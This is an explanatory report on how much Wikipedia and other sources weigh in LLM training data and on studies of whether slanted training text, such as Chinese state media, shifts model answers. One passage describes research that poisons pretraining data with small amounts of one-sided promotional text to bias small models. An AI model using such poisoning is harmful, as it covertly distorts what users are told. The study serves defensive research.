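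OpenAI and Meta both favoured Wikipedia by making more passes through it in training than through their main web crawls. Wikipedia made up about 3% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Training made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but covered less than half of the filtered web crawl. For Meta's first LLaMA (2023), Wikipedia's share was 4.5%, with 2.45 passes, compared with 1.1 for the main web crawl.

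Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is very different. The institute publishes all of the model's training data, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe in *Olmo 3* (2025). They had 3.69 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, and the pretraining mix included 2.51 billion of them, or about 0.68 of a pass. Those tokens made up 0.04% of the mix's 5.93 trillion. The mix left out more than a third of the articles and book pages entirely.

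The mix included 4.51 trillion of the 8.14 trillion tokens available from the web crawl, or 0.55 of a pass, so a Wikipedia article was still slightly more likely to be included than an average web page. But within each topic, the developers discarded the worst 40% of web pages and repeated the best up to seven times. They also gave mathematical web pages about 4.5 passes and computer code three. Wikipedia made up about 0.04% of both the available text and the mix, so it got almost no extra weight. Ettinger and colleagues explain that valuable sources may be too small to make a difference in pretraining, and that developers do better to save them for mid-training.

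Soofi S, a German-English model from a publicly funded German consortium, is a counterexample. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source used to train it. The plan was to make five passes through the 10 billion tokens of English Wikipedia in the first phase of training and two in the second, compared with three first-phase passes through the best English web pages. Training covered about 87% of the text prepared for the first phase and slightly more than all of the text for the second, so the actual figures for Wikipedia were about 4.3 and 2.1 passes. Even with this repetition, English Wikipedia made up only 0.22% of the training text in the first phase and 0.32% in the second.

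The chip maker NVIDIA also favours Wikipedia in its Nemotron 3 models. Droste and colleagues quote Wikipedia's share of the training data for the smallest model as 0.6% in the first phase and 1.3% in the second. At 0.6%, every 10 trillion tokens of training would include 60 billion from Wikipedia, enough for six passes through a set the size of Soofi's. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the second phase relies mainly on high-quality datasets such as Wikipedia. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the general rule of weighting datasets in proportion to their estimated quality. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) still lists Wikipedia as one of 19 separate categories.

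Some developers add no separate copy of Wikipedia. The model in *OPEN-1B* (2026) was trained on four public collections, two of them filtered web text, with 0.89 of a pass through each. Its only Wikipedia text was whatever those collections contained. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), an experiment with small models, Wikipedia makes up 6% of the 60-billion-token mixture. Despite this high share, the largest of those models was trained on each article less than once on average, because its training covered only 50 billion tokens.

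| Model | Wikipedia's share | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3% | 3.4 |
| First LLaMA (2023) | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Olmo 3 (2025), pretraining | 0.04% | 0.68 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025), two phases | 0.6%, then 1.3% | not given |
| Soofi S (2026), English, two phases | 0.22%, then 0.32% | about 4.3, then 2.1 |
| OPEN-1B (2026) | no separate copy | – |
| Small experimental models (2026) | 6% | 0.2 to 0.8 |

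The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish comparable figures. Companies and research institutions rarely release details of how they mix their training data, according to *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models* (Peng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). The open recipes vary too widely to support a guess about the closed ones, from less than one pass over Wikipedia to more than six.

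More passes over Wikipedia don't necessarily mean that a model remembers more, so the number of passes isn't a reliable measure of Wikipedia's influence. The larger version of Olmo 3 beat Soofi S on NaturalQuestions, a test of factual recall built on Wikipedia articles, although it was trained on Wikipedia about a tenth as many times. Its higher score may partly reflect that it uses all of its 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for each token, while Soofi S uses only about 3 billion.

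Wikipedia's share of the whole training corpus can also understate its influence, because most of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens have nothing to do with any war. Wikipedia's influence on a model's account of a particular battle depends on its share of the text about that battle. For a heavily covered subject such as Hamas, that share is small. But an English Wikipedia article about fighting in a village in Donetsk, together with copies of it, might be most of the model's training text on the subject. The published shares don't distinguish between these cases.

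### How developers choose the weights

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) review the methods in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*. An early rule of thumb was to repeat sources with a reputation for quality, and Wikipedia was the standard example. A common default is proportional sampling, in which each source's share matches its size. Temperature-based sampling lets developers shift weight towards small sources by adjusting one number, T:

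new share of source i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is source i's proportional share, and the sum runs over all sources. When T = 1, each source keeps its proportional share, and as T rises the shares become more equal.

Suppose a developer has only Olmo 3's web pool of 8,140 billion tokens and its 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Proportional sampling gives Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.045% of the training tokens. With a temperature of T = 2, shares are proportional to the square roots of the sizes, about 90.2 and 1.92, so Wikipedia and Wikibooks get 2.1%. A run of 5.93 trillion tokens would then repeat their text more than 33 times. Earlier research that Ettinger and colleagues cite found rapidly diminishing returns after a handful of repeats, so this much repetition is wasteful. Developers mostly use temperature to balance languages, and some methods cap the number of repeats.

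Olmo 3's developers chose the weights by experiment. They trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They used the results to estimate how any other mixture would perform, then picked the one with the best predicted average, with a limit of roughly four to seven repeats of the data. Wikipedia's low weight therefore does not reflect a judgment about its reliability. None of the questions tested whether disputed events were described fairly, so the procedure did not take an article's framing into account.

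An earlier experiment suggests that developers with a good web filter have less reason to give Wikipedia and other curated sources extra weight. *DataComp-LM* (2024) took four sets of web text and replaced a third of each with material from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and a question-and-answer site. This raised the trained model's score by 1.4 to 2.2 points for the three weaker web sets, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for the best-filtered set. The models were small, and all five kinds of material were added together, so the drop can't be attributed to Wikipedia alone.

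Developers also inherit one another's choices when they reuse data. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of its model's 12.5 trillion training tokens come from data that NVIDIA released. The NVIDIA datasets it lists cover web text, code, mathematics, law and specialised synthetic material. None is a separate Wikipedia set, so reusing them doesn't reproduce the weight NVIDIA gives to Wikipedia, although it does bring in some of NVIDIA's synthetic text.

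### Copies and filters

Some developers remove Wikipedia from their web crawl to avoid duplicating a copy they add separately. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes filtering out Wikipedia and other common high-quality sources for this reason. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) likewise describes removing web pages from any domain that another of its datasets already covered. Both filters work by web address, so they miss Wikipedia articles on the many other websites that republish them, which Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to do.

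Wikipedia can also influence which other pages a model is trained on. To build a typical quality filter, developers give a simple program examples of good pages and ordinary ones. The program learns which words and short phrases distinguish them, then scores every page in the crawl, and the developers keep the pages with the highest scores. GPT-3's developers included Wikipedia among the good examples, and LLaMA's used pages that Wikipedia cites.

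Training a quality filter on pages that Wikipedia cites could affect how it scores articles on wars, because Wikipedia's source ratings influence which outlets its editors cite. If editors hardly ever cite RT, few of the filter's examples of good writing will use RT's vocabulary, and the filter might score a page that uses "special military operation" slightly lower. The effect is probably weak, since such a filter mostly detects style and subject matter, and spam differs from good writing far more than one news agency differs from another.

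Newer filters rely less on Wikipedia. In the *DataComp-LM* tests, a model trained on text selected by a Wikipedia-based filter scored 35.7. Another model scored 41.0 with a filter based on answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Olmo 3's developers based their filter on the same two kinds of example, plus chatbot conversations. Lucie's developers still used a score from a tool called CCNet, which reflects how well a small model trained on Wikipedia can predict a page. Their filter was also loose, removing only pages with extremely high or low scores.

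### Text that models write from Wikipedia

Olmo 3's mid-training gives Wikipedia far more weight than its pretraining does. Ettinger and colleagues used another model, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, to write reading-comprehension questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages. This material makes up 3 billion of the 100 billion tokens in the mid-training mix, or 3%, which is about 70 times Wikipedia's share of pretraining. Olmo 3 was trained on more tokens of this material than of the original articles.

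The previous model, OLMo 2, was trained on the articles themselves during mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the mid-training pool, and according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the text was unchanged from pretraining. One full pass through this text would make up 3.7% of a 100-billion-token sample.

The timing may increase the effect. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which models memorised text most strongly near the end of training, so they concentrated on mid-training when they removed test questions from their data. If the same is true of names and emphasis, 3 billion tokens in mid-training could have more effect than 3 billion at the start.

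A question-and-answer set can carry a framing particularly directly. If a passage calls an event a massacre, the generated question may be "When did the massacre take place?", with a date as the answer. The model is then trained to supply the date in response to a question that presupposes the name. Olmo 3's developers wanted to improve reading comprehension and report gains on tests of it, but they do not report checking how the questions describe disputed events.

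SYNTH, a dataset from the French company Pleias, takes this approach furthest. According to *SYNTH* (2025), the dataset starts from about 50,000 "vital articles", which Wikipedia's editors have selected over two decades as topics every encyclopedia should cover, plus additions in specialised fields. Fine-tuned models expand these into questions with worked reasoning, conversations, editing tasks and creative writing. Droste and colleagues put the English part at 60 billion tokens. About a fifth of SYNTH is in other languages, so the total is around 75 billion, or roughly 1.5 million tokens per vital article, though some of the material, such as the arithmetic problems, comes from elsewhere.

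Pleias chose Wikipedia so that every factual claim in the generated text could be traced to encyclopedic content. This is a sensible precaution against invented facts, but it makes Wikipedia the standard of truth for the whole dataset. Training a model only on SYNTH excludes independent news reports that might describe the same war differently. The selection of articles also affects which disputes reach the model. A long article about a major war has a good chance of being on the list, while one about a disputed village almost certainly isn't. SYNTH therefore amplifies the articles watched by the most editors and leaves out neglected ones.

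The models trained entirely on SYNTH so far are small, with at most 321 million parameters. Larger models mix it with other data. The plan for Soofi S's first training phase included two passes over SYNTH's English part, for a total of 120 billion tokens, or 0.5% of that phase, compared with 50 billion from English Wikipedia itself. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared eight datasets by training the same small model on each. SYNTH scored 10.03, and the best filtered web text scored 13.77. On that evidence, developers have little reason to replace web text with SYNTH, although the paper's tests may not measure the reasoning skills its creators were aiming for.

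Niklaus and colleagues also tested a prompt, originally from an NVIDIA dataset, that has a model paraphrase web pages in the formal English typical of Wikipedia. A partisan blog post paraphrased this way could sound like an encyclopedia entry but keep its original content, including its author's choice of names. A chatbot's use of encyclopedic prose to describe a war is therefore poor evidence that it learned the framing from Wikipedia.

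### What survives extraction

Wikipedia stores its articles in a markup language full of templates, links and codes, which developers convert to plain text before training. Olmo 3's developers used a free program called WikiExtractor, then dropped any page of 25 words or fewer. They mention only that the program removed markup. In its usual configuration, it keeps the prose of articles, discards footnotes, tables, summary boxes and category labels, and skips talk pages.

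This removes some of the framing that editors fight over. A model trained only on such text would not be exposed to "State of Israel" in a field labelled "Perpetrator", or to an article's categories. The banner that warns readers of a neutrality dispute is also a template, so it normally disappears too.

The loss of footnotes has the opposite effect. If an article states, "The militia burned the village," and cites the other side's defence ministry in a footnote, a careful reader can check whose claim it is, but the model gets only a bare statement of fact. If the editor had written, "According to the defence ministry, the militia burned the village," the attribution would have survived. Attribution in the sentence itself, which Wales wanted for the claim of genocide, therefore matters even more for models than for human readers.

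Newer datasets keep more of each Wikipedia page. Pleias used Structured Wikipedia, from the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service for large users. The service's software takes the web page after the site has filled in the templates and divides the article into clean sections. A dataset in this form can store a summary box as labelled fields, so whether "Perpetrator: State of Israel" reaches a model depends on which fields the developer includes. The English set used for Soofi S has nearly three times as many tokens as Olmo 3's Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined. Fuller extraction probably explains much of the difference, though the two counts may use different tokenizers and Wikipedia keeps growing.

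### Which version of an article a model reads

Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. Its web crawl combines 104 collections made between mid-2013 and the end of 2024. A model can therefore learn from several versions of the same article, and the March 2023 copy may be older than the other recent versions.

In October 2023, an edit that the ADL criticised moved most of the accusations against Hamas from Wikipedia's "Hamas" article to a separate page. Olmo 3's Wikipedia snapshot is seven months older than that edit, so it contains the article as it was before the move. Olmo 3 may not have been trained on even that version, since only about two-thirds of the snapshot's text went into the pretraining mix.

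The edited version could have arrived through the web crawl only if the developers kept pages from wikipedia.org. They filtered web addresses using lists of banned words from two earlier projects. The developers of one of these, RefinedWeb, had also removed Wikipedia in a separate step. Ettinger and colleagues say their address filter removes spam and adult content, and they don't mention removing Wikipedia. The banned words are unlikely to match an address ending in "wiki/Hamas", so the page was probably still in the crawl after this step, though their description of the filter doesn't confirm this.

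The developers then removed duplicates, starting with exact copies. To find near-copies, they broke each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens, then divided the number of runs two documents share by the number of distinct runs across both. If two versions of an article share 9,000 runs and each has 1,000 of its own, the result is 9,000 ÷ 11,000, or 0.82. This is above the target of 0.80, so they count as duplicates. If they share 8,000 runs and each has 2,000 of its own, the result is 0.67 and both stay. Moving several sections out of an article could easily make that much difference.

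The developers divided the documents into 32 groups and searched each group separately for near-copies. Among near-copies in the same group, the program kept the one with the latest crawl date. Two versions in different groups would both survive, however similar they were. If the crawl contained 50 slightly different versions of "Hamas", spread at random, about 25 would remain, one in each group that had any. A further step cut long repeated passages, again within separate groups, so some of those versions would have lost paragraphs. Even within a group, the copy crawled last might not have the latest edits. If a site copied the article in 2021 and still displayed that text in December 2024, the program would keep that copy instead of the Wikipedia page crawled a month earlier.

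The developers then scored the surviving versions for quality. They would have discarded a version in the bottom 40% for its topic and might have repeated one near the top up to seven times. So a version from the crawl could easily outweigh the dedicated copy, which appeared in training at most once.

The model could still learn from the moved material if the separate page passed the same filters. Olmo 3 was pretrained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so a long article would have been split anyway. The edit mainly changes which facts appear close together.

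For articles that didn't exist in March 2023, the crawl matters much more. "Gaza genocide" began in December 2023 under a different title, so Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia doesn't include it. The crawl could have picked it up under both its first title and its current one. Wales objected to the article's opening in November 2025. If editors wrote that opening after 2024, the crawl couldn't have captured it, but more recent training data could include it. Motif 3's corpus, for example, includes text collected up to March 2026.

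## Whether slanted training text slants answers

The third premise of the inheritance argument is that models learn framing as well as facts from their training text. The fourth is that post-training does not remove that framing. The cleanest test would be to train a large model twice, changing only the slant of some of the text, and compare the answers. That costs too much for academic researchers, and the companies that could afford it don't publish how they train their models, so researchers have relied on partial tests. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports the fullest set, though it studies Chinese state media rather than Wikipedia.

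Most of the paper's six studies measure valence, or how favourable an answer is to a government. Valence and framing overlap, but an answer can use one side's names for things without praising anyone.

### State media in web data

The first study looked for state wording in CulturaX, an open dataset that its creators built from web crawls. The researchers started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts, and the other about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, their measure of overlap is:

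similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the page × sequences in the article)

If a page and an article each have 400 sequences, they reach the cut-off of 0.2 when they share 80. A page with 1,600 sequences and an article with 100 also need to share 80, so a long page counts only if it contains most of the short article. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other estimated 95%.

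About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Only about 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording reached the dataset through other sites.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. They also used the same method to match the text of about 746,000 Chinese Wikipedia articles and found it in 0.13% of documents. By that measure, state-coordinated text is about 12 times as common. The larger ratio is fair if documents are counted only by web address, since Chinese government and court sites supplied 1.65% of them and Wikipedia 0.04%. Both ratios describe a web crawl, and a developer who adds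 a separate copy of Wikipedia to the training data, or repeats it, would narrow the gap.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state outlets' own sites in FineWeb, another open web corpus. Their figure for Chinese is only 0.2% because they did not look for copies on other sites. State media supplied 1.0% of the Russian pages, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 17.8% of the Uyghur. These figures include public broadcasters with editorial independence, but outlets under state control published nearly 60% of the state-media pages in Belarusian and Uyghur. In such languages, a Wikipedia article on a war may be a minor source compared with a government's own account.

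In English, by contrast, state media never made up more than about 0.6% of the pages in a crawl. But the proportion of those pages that came from outlets under state control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last steep rise mainly to independent broadcasters blocking the crawlers. They also found about 216,000 English articles from Russian state outlets, compared with about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. The two sometimes described the same events in opposing terms. A Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia annexed it.

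### Memorised phrases

The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on this material, which their developers don't disclose. A statistical program picked out 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and about as many typical of the other text. The researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a phrase as memorised if less than 40% of the characters had to be changed to turn the model's ending into the real one.

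The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other web phrases. If anything, the comparison favored the web phrases, many of which were standard website disclaimers. In a large sample of Chinese text, 44% of the web phrases' openings had only one ending, compared with 6% for the state phrases. A stricter cut-off of 20% roughly halved the rates.

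The researchers chose the phrases most likely to stick, so these percentages don't measure how much of Chinese state media the models had memorised. Many of the phrases were slogans about Xi Jinping's thought that recur across thousands of articles. Completing a slogan shows that a model has seen the wording, but not that it will express the same view in its answers. A model could likewise memorise the opening sentence of a Wikipedia article and still attribute the claim to its source when someone asks about it.

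### Adding slanted text to a model

The third study tested whether the text changes the answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining in three separate versions:

- One learned from scripted news.
- Another learned from unscripted articles in the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.
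- The last learned from general Chinese web pages of similar length, after the researchers had removed anything close to state-coordinated text.

Every version then received the same brief instruction training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese, at ten points in its training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the original model's answer. If the extra text had no effect, the new version's answer should be judged more favourable in about half of these comparisons.

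After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. The two control texts also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative, because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar topics.

In one of their examples, the models were asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted news answered that it is not, and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news also answered that it is not, and added that China's socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy". That is the state's own term for its system, so training on scripted news changed the answer's framing as well as making it more favourable.

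The 6,400 examples were a small amount of text, with at most 512 tokens each and 3.3 million in total. Olmo 3's mid-training includes about 900 times that amount of question-and-answer text based on Wikipedia, though that text covers every subject and is mixed with 97 billion tokens of other material.

Two features of the experiment made the model easy to influence. It learned the slanted text last before its instruction training, and later text tends to have more effect than earlier text. It had also seen little other Chinese text that could offset the slant. The win rate has a separate limitation: it measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so the score would be very high even if every answer changed only slightly. To address this, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. They also repeated the experiment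 with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over more to languages that share written characters with Chinese, particularly Japanese, than to others such as Spanish and Russian. If the same is true of Wikipedia's framings, a slanted Hebrew article would affect answers in Hebrew more than answers in English.

Slanted text can affect a model even when it is mixed in throughout training rather than added at the end. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This text made up at most 0.1% of the training data. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two sentences that differed only in which company they praised. Their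 largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company 11 to 19 percentage points more often than a model trained without the slanted text.

That is good evidence that a small amount of consistent text can shift a model. But the added text stated the preference outright, in questions and answers much like those in the test. Wikipedia's framings are mostly less direct, and its articles are rarely written as answers to the questions people later ask.

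### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They picked that answer 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, which is close to chance.

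In a larger comparison judged by a language model, the Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model showed the larger gap. Using human ratings to correct the judge's errors changed the results little. The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with 952 real ones about Xi or the Communist Party, most of them from ChatGPT users. The gap appeared again in every model.

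State media may not be the only cause. Chinese people might write more favourably about China even with a free press, as people in other countries may about their own. In the third study, ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama's answers more favourable, which gives this some support. But those pages came from a censored internet, so removing the scripted articles did not remove the state's influence.

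The sixth study was designed partly to separate these explanations. It compared answers in the national language with answers in English for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. Answers in the national language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, they differed little from the English answers, and in some models they were more critical. This pattern counts against ordinary patriotism as the explanation, because a gap caused by patriotism should not depend on press freedom. The results were mostly the same when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

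This is still a correlation between countries. A country with little press freedom may also have less text online in its language, and developers may have done less post-training in that language. The 37 countries include Israel and Ukraine but not Russia or any country where Arabic is the main language, so the study can't compare the two sides of either war.

The tests used older models, from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues reran three of the studies on models that were current when the paper came out and reported the results on a companion website. The newer models completed far more of the state phrases, and all of them still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

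*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), an audit of models that process images as well as text, comes closer to measuring framing. Answers used framing aligned with the Chinese state in 16.0% of trials with Chinese prompts and 5.9% of trials with English prompts. The increase with Chinese prompts was similar for models from different countries, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a Chinese developer. Outright refusals were rarer, at 4.1% of all answers, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed most of the state's influence on these models.

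### What carries over to Wikipedia

Together these studies are strong evidence that slanted training text can slant a model's answers, including in commercial products. Waight and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when an institution produces a great deal of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mostly in one country. They also ran a smaller study of official advice on vaccination schedules, with material on 41 schedules from more than 59 countries. The results suggest that institutions other than state media can influence models too.

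English Wikipedia's coverage of a major war meets few of these conditions. Hundreds of Chinese newspapers may print the same script, whereas each Wikipedia edition normally has one main article on an event. Copies on other sites, repeated training passes and synthetic text expose a model to that article's content more often, but the training data also includes an enormous amount of English reporting on the war. Hebrew and Ukrainian articles fit the conditions better, as do English articles about obscure villages or militias.

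The experiment on Llama 2 is also a poor guide to the size of the effect, because the model had seen little or no Chinese state-coordinated media beforehand. An English-language model that has already learned from millions of passages about Gaza would probably change less after training on 6,400 more.

The difference between valence and framing matters even more. In the comparisons judged by a language model, the judge was asked which answer reflected more positively on a country. It would probably score two answers as equal if they differed only in writing "Kiev" or "Kyiv", although that choice was a contested framing. Valence also has the same weakness as Rozado's sentiment scores, since an accurate answer about an army's crimes is unfavourable to that army. The exchange about autocracy and the audit of image models suggest that framing and valence shift together, but both concern a state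 that repeats its preferred terms constantly. Wikipedia's editors usually write more drily, and a model may learn less from a name that appears once in a title than from a repeated slogan.

### Political slant in open training data

Another group of studies compares whole training collections with the models trained on them. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled English documents from the data behind three open models: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had other language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also measured where the documents stood on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection:

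stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

If 300 documents support stricter migration rules and 100 oppose them, the documents' stance is (300 − 100) ÷ 400, or 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides. They used 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each, because models often change their answer when the wording changes.

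| Training text | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, mid-training | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Olmo 3, post-training on example answers | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, post-training on preferred answers | 4.46 | 0.93 |

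The average correlation between the stances in a model's training data and those in its answers was 0.88, and most of the models already showed this correlation before any post-training. But each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the stances in the different training collections correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's answers would match Olmo 3's data almost as well as Falcon's own. To show that a model takes its stances from its own data, researchers would need collections that disagree. Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training data did not overlap, but the collections could still share a slant. They describe the link as an association, not a cause.

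*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares language models' political leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with their training data and with Americans' survey answers. The models' leanings matched the training data more closely, which makes it less likely that the models simply reflect what most people think.

Neither study isolates Wikipedia's influence. Wikipedia made up about 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so we can infer almost nothing about its influence from the balance between left and right in that mix. The left-right scale also fits wars poorly, because we can't tell from a text's left-leaning view of taxes what term it uses for the October 7 attacks.

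### What post-training changes

Post-training can replace a learned framing, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the examples cover. Suppose a base model would call a battle a "massacre" 70% of the time and an "attack" 30% of the time. If raters consistently prefer answers with "attack", training raises the probability of that word. If they only compare answers about who was to blame for the war, the model may learn to attribute opinions to their sources without changing how often it says "massacre". It might also start attributing opinions in answers to other questions, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

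Developers can also train for neutrality directly. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to answer sensitive questions according to Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The people who wrote the training examples read that policy and tried to follow it. A model that learned to follow it well would drop some framings that Wikipedia's editors had failed to remove. But a model can judge how much weight each view deserves only from text it has learned or looks up. If its sources underrepresent one side, an answer could attribute every claim correctly and still be slanted.

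Graf and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence that post-training can counteract slanted training text. They gave their models ordinary chat and safety training that contained none of the one-sided text. In the largest model, the shift fell from 11–19 points to 2–3. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones, which is encouraging, although even the largest was tiny by commercial standards.

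In the Llama experiment, by contrast, the slant survived instruction training. Language probably explains part of the difference. Waight and colleagues used 6,706 training examples, mostly in English, but asked their questions in Chinese. When they translated the same examples into Chinese, the pro-government effect became weaker. Graf's team trained and tested only in English. Developers who do most of their post-training in English may therefore leave more of the original slant in other languages. This would also help explain why commercial models still answered differently in Chinese and English after far more post-training than either experiment used.

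Post-training can also reinforce a slant, as it did with Olmo 3's existing political lean. Among the example answers used in post-training, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, compared with less than two to one in the pretraining data. A smaller share of the example answers were political, but they took significantly stronger stances on five of the eight issues. After post-training, the model's stances pointed the same way as before.

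A developer's decisions can matter more than the language of the question. On questions about China, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o 99% of the time, in both English and Chinese. Its training data, its post-training and Chinese regulation could all have contributed. A chatbot's answers can also change after training. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot, Grok, had steered it towards one political topic.

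None of these experiments tested the ordinary factual questions that the fourth premise also covers, such as the date of a battle with a contested name. Questions about Xi Jinping or migration policy are obviously political, so developers have good reason to train models to handle them.

Some developers try to remove slanted text before training instead. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses other views and leaves mostly the state's position online. Filtering avoids relying on post-training to undo what the model has learned, but developers must decide which topics the law has distorted, much as Wikipedia's editors decide which outlets to trust. A filter that dropped everything in Russian about the war would also drop Russian Wikipedia's article on the invasion, whose editors kept the word "invasion"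 despite the fines.

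## What chatbots take from Wikipedia when they answer

When a chatbot opens a Wikipedia article to answer a question about a war, an edit to the live page can change the answer within hours. Filtering and post-training can change what the model has learned about the war, but they don't change the article it opens. The chatbot usually links to the pages it found, but an ordinary answer doesn't show which training documents contributed to it.

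The simplest way to tell whether a chatbot retrieved a framing or learned it in training is to ask the same question with web search on and off. A framing that appears only with search on probably came from the retrieved pages. If it appears both times, the model had probably learned it already, though not necessarily from Wikipedia.

### From question to answer

When someone asks a chatbot what happened at Nuseirat in June 2024, the model first decides whether to search. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected answers from four AI search engines to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A small share of the 2,848 answers cited no sources, which suggests that the models sometimes relied on what they had learned in training.

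If the model searches, it turns the question into one or more queries. "Nuseirat hostage rescue" and "Nuseirat massacre" are likely to bring up different news reports. Before editors merged the two Wikipedia articles in January 2025, these queries would probably have brought up different articles too. A user who prefers one name may therefore get sources that use the same name.

The search engine ranks the pages it finds, and the system often gives the model only some passages from them. One paragraph of an article might give a death toll, and the next might explain that the two sides dispute it. If the model receives only the first paragraph, the toll looks undisputed, even if editors balanced the article carefully.

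The model then writes the answer, and it can keep a passage's wording, replace it or attribute it to someone. Post-training influences which it does. The system also attaches links to sources. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that the search products of Perplexity, OpenAI and Google differ in how many links they give and how they present them. A linked page may not support the sentence beside the link. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cited sources did not predict whether its answers were accurate or grounded in those sources.

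### Wikipedia passages on disputed territories

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, tested how Wikipedia passages change models' answers. Their dataset, BordIRlines, builds on a list of 251 disputed territories from *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023). It has 720 questions in 49 languages, such as whether Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast that Morocco claims, belongs to Spain or Morocco. The researchers asked about each territory in English and in its claimants' languages. For each question, an automatic search picked ten paragraphs from Wikipedia articles on the territory and its claimants, and the model had to name one claimant as the owner.

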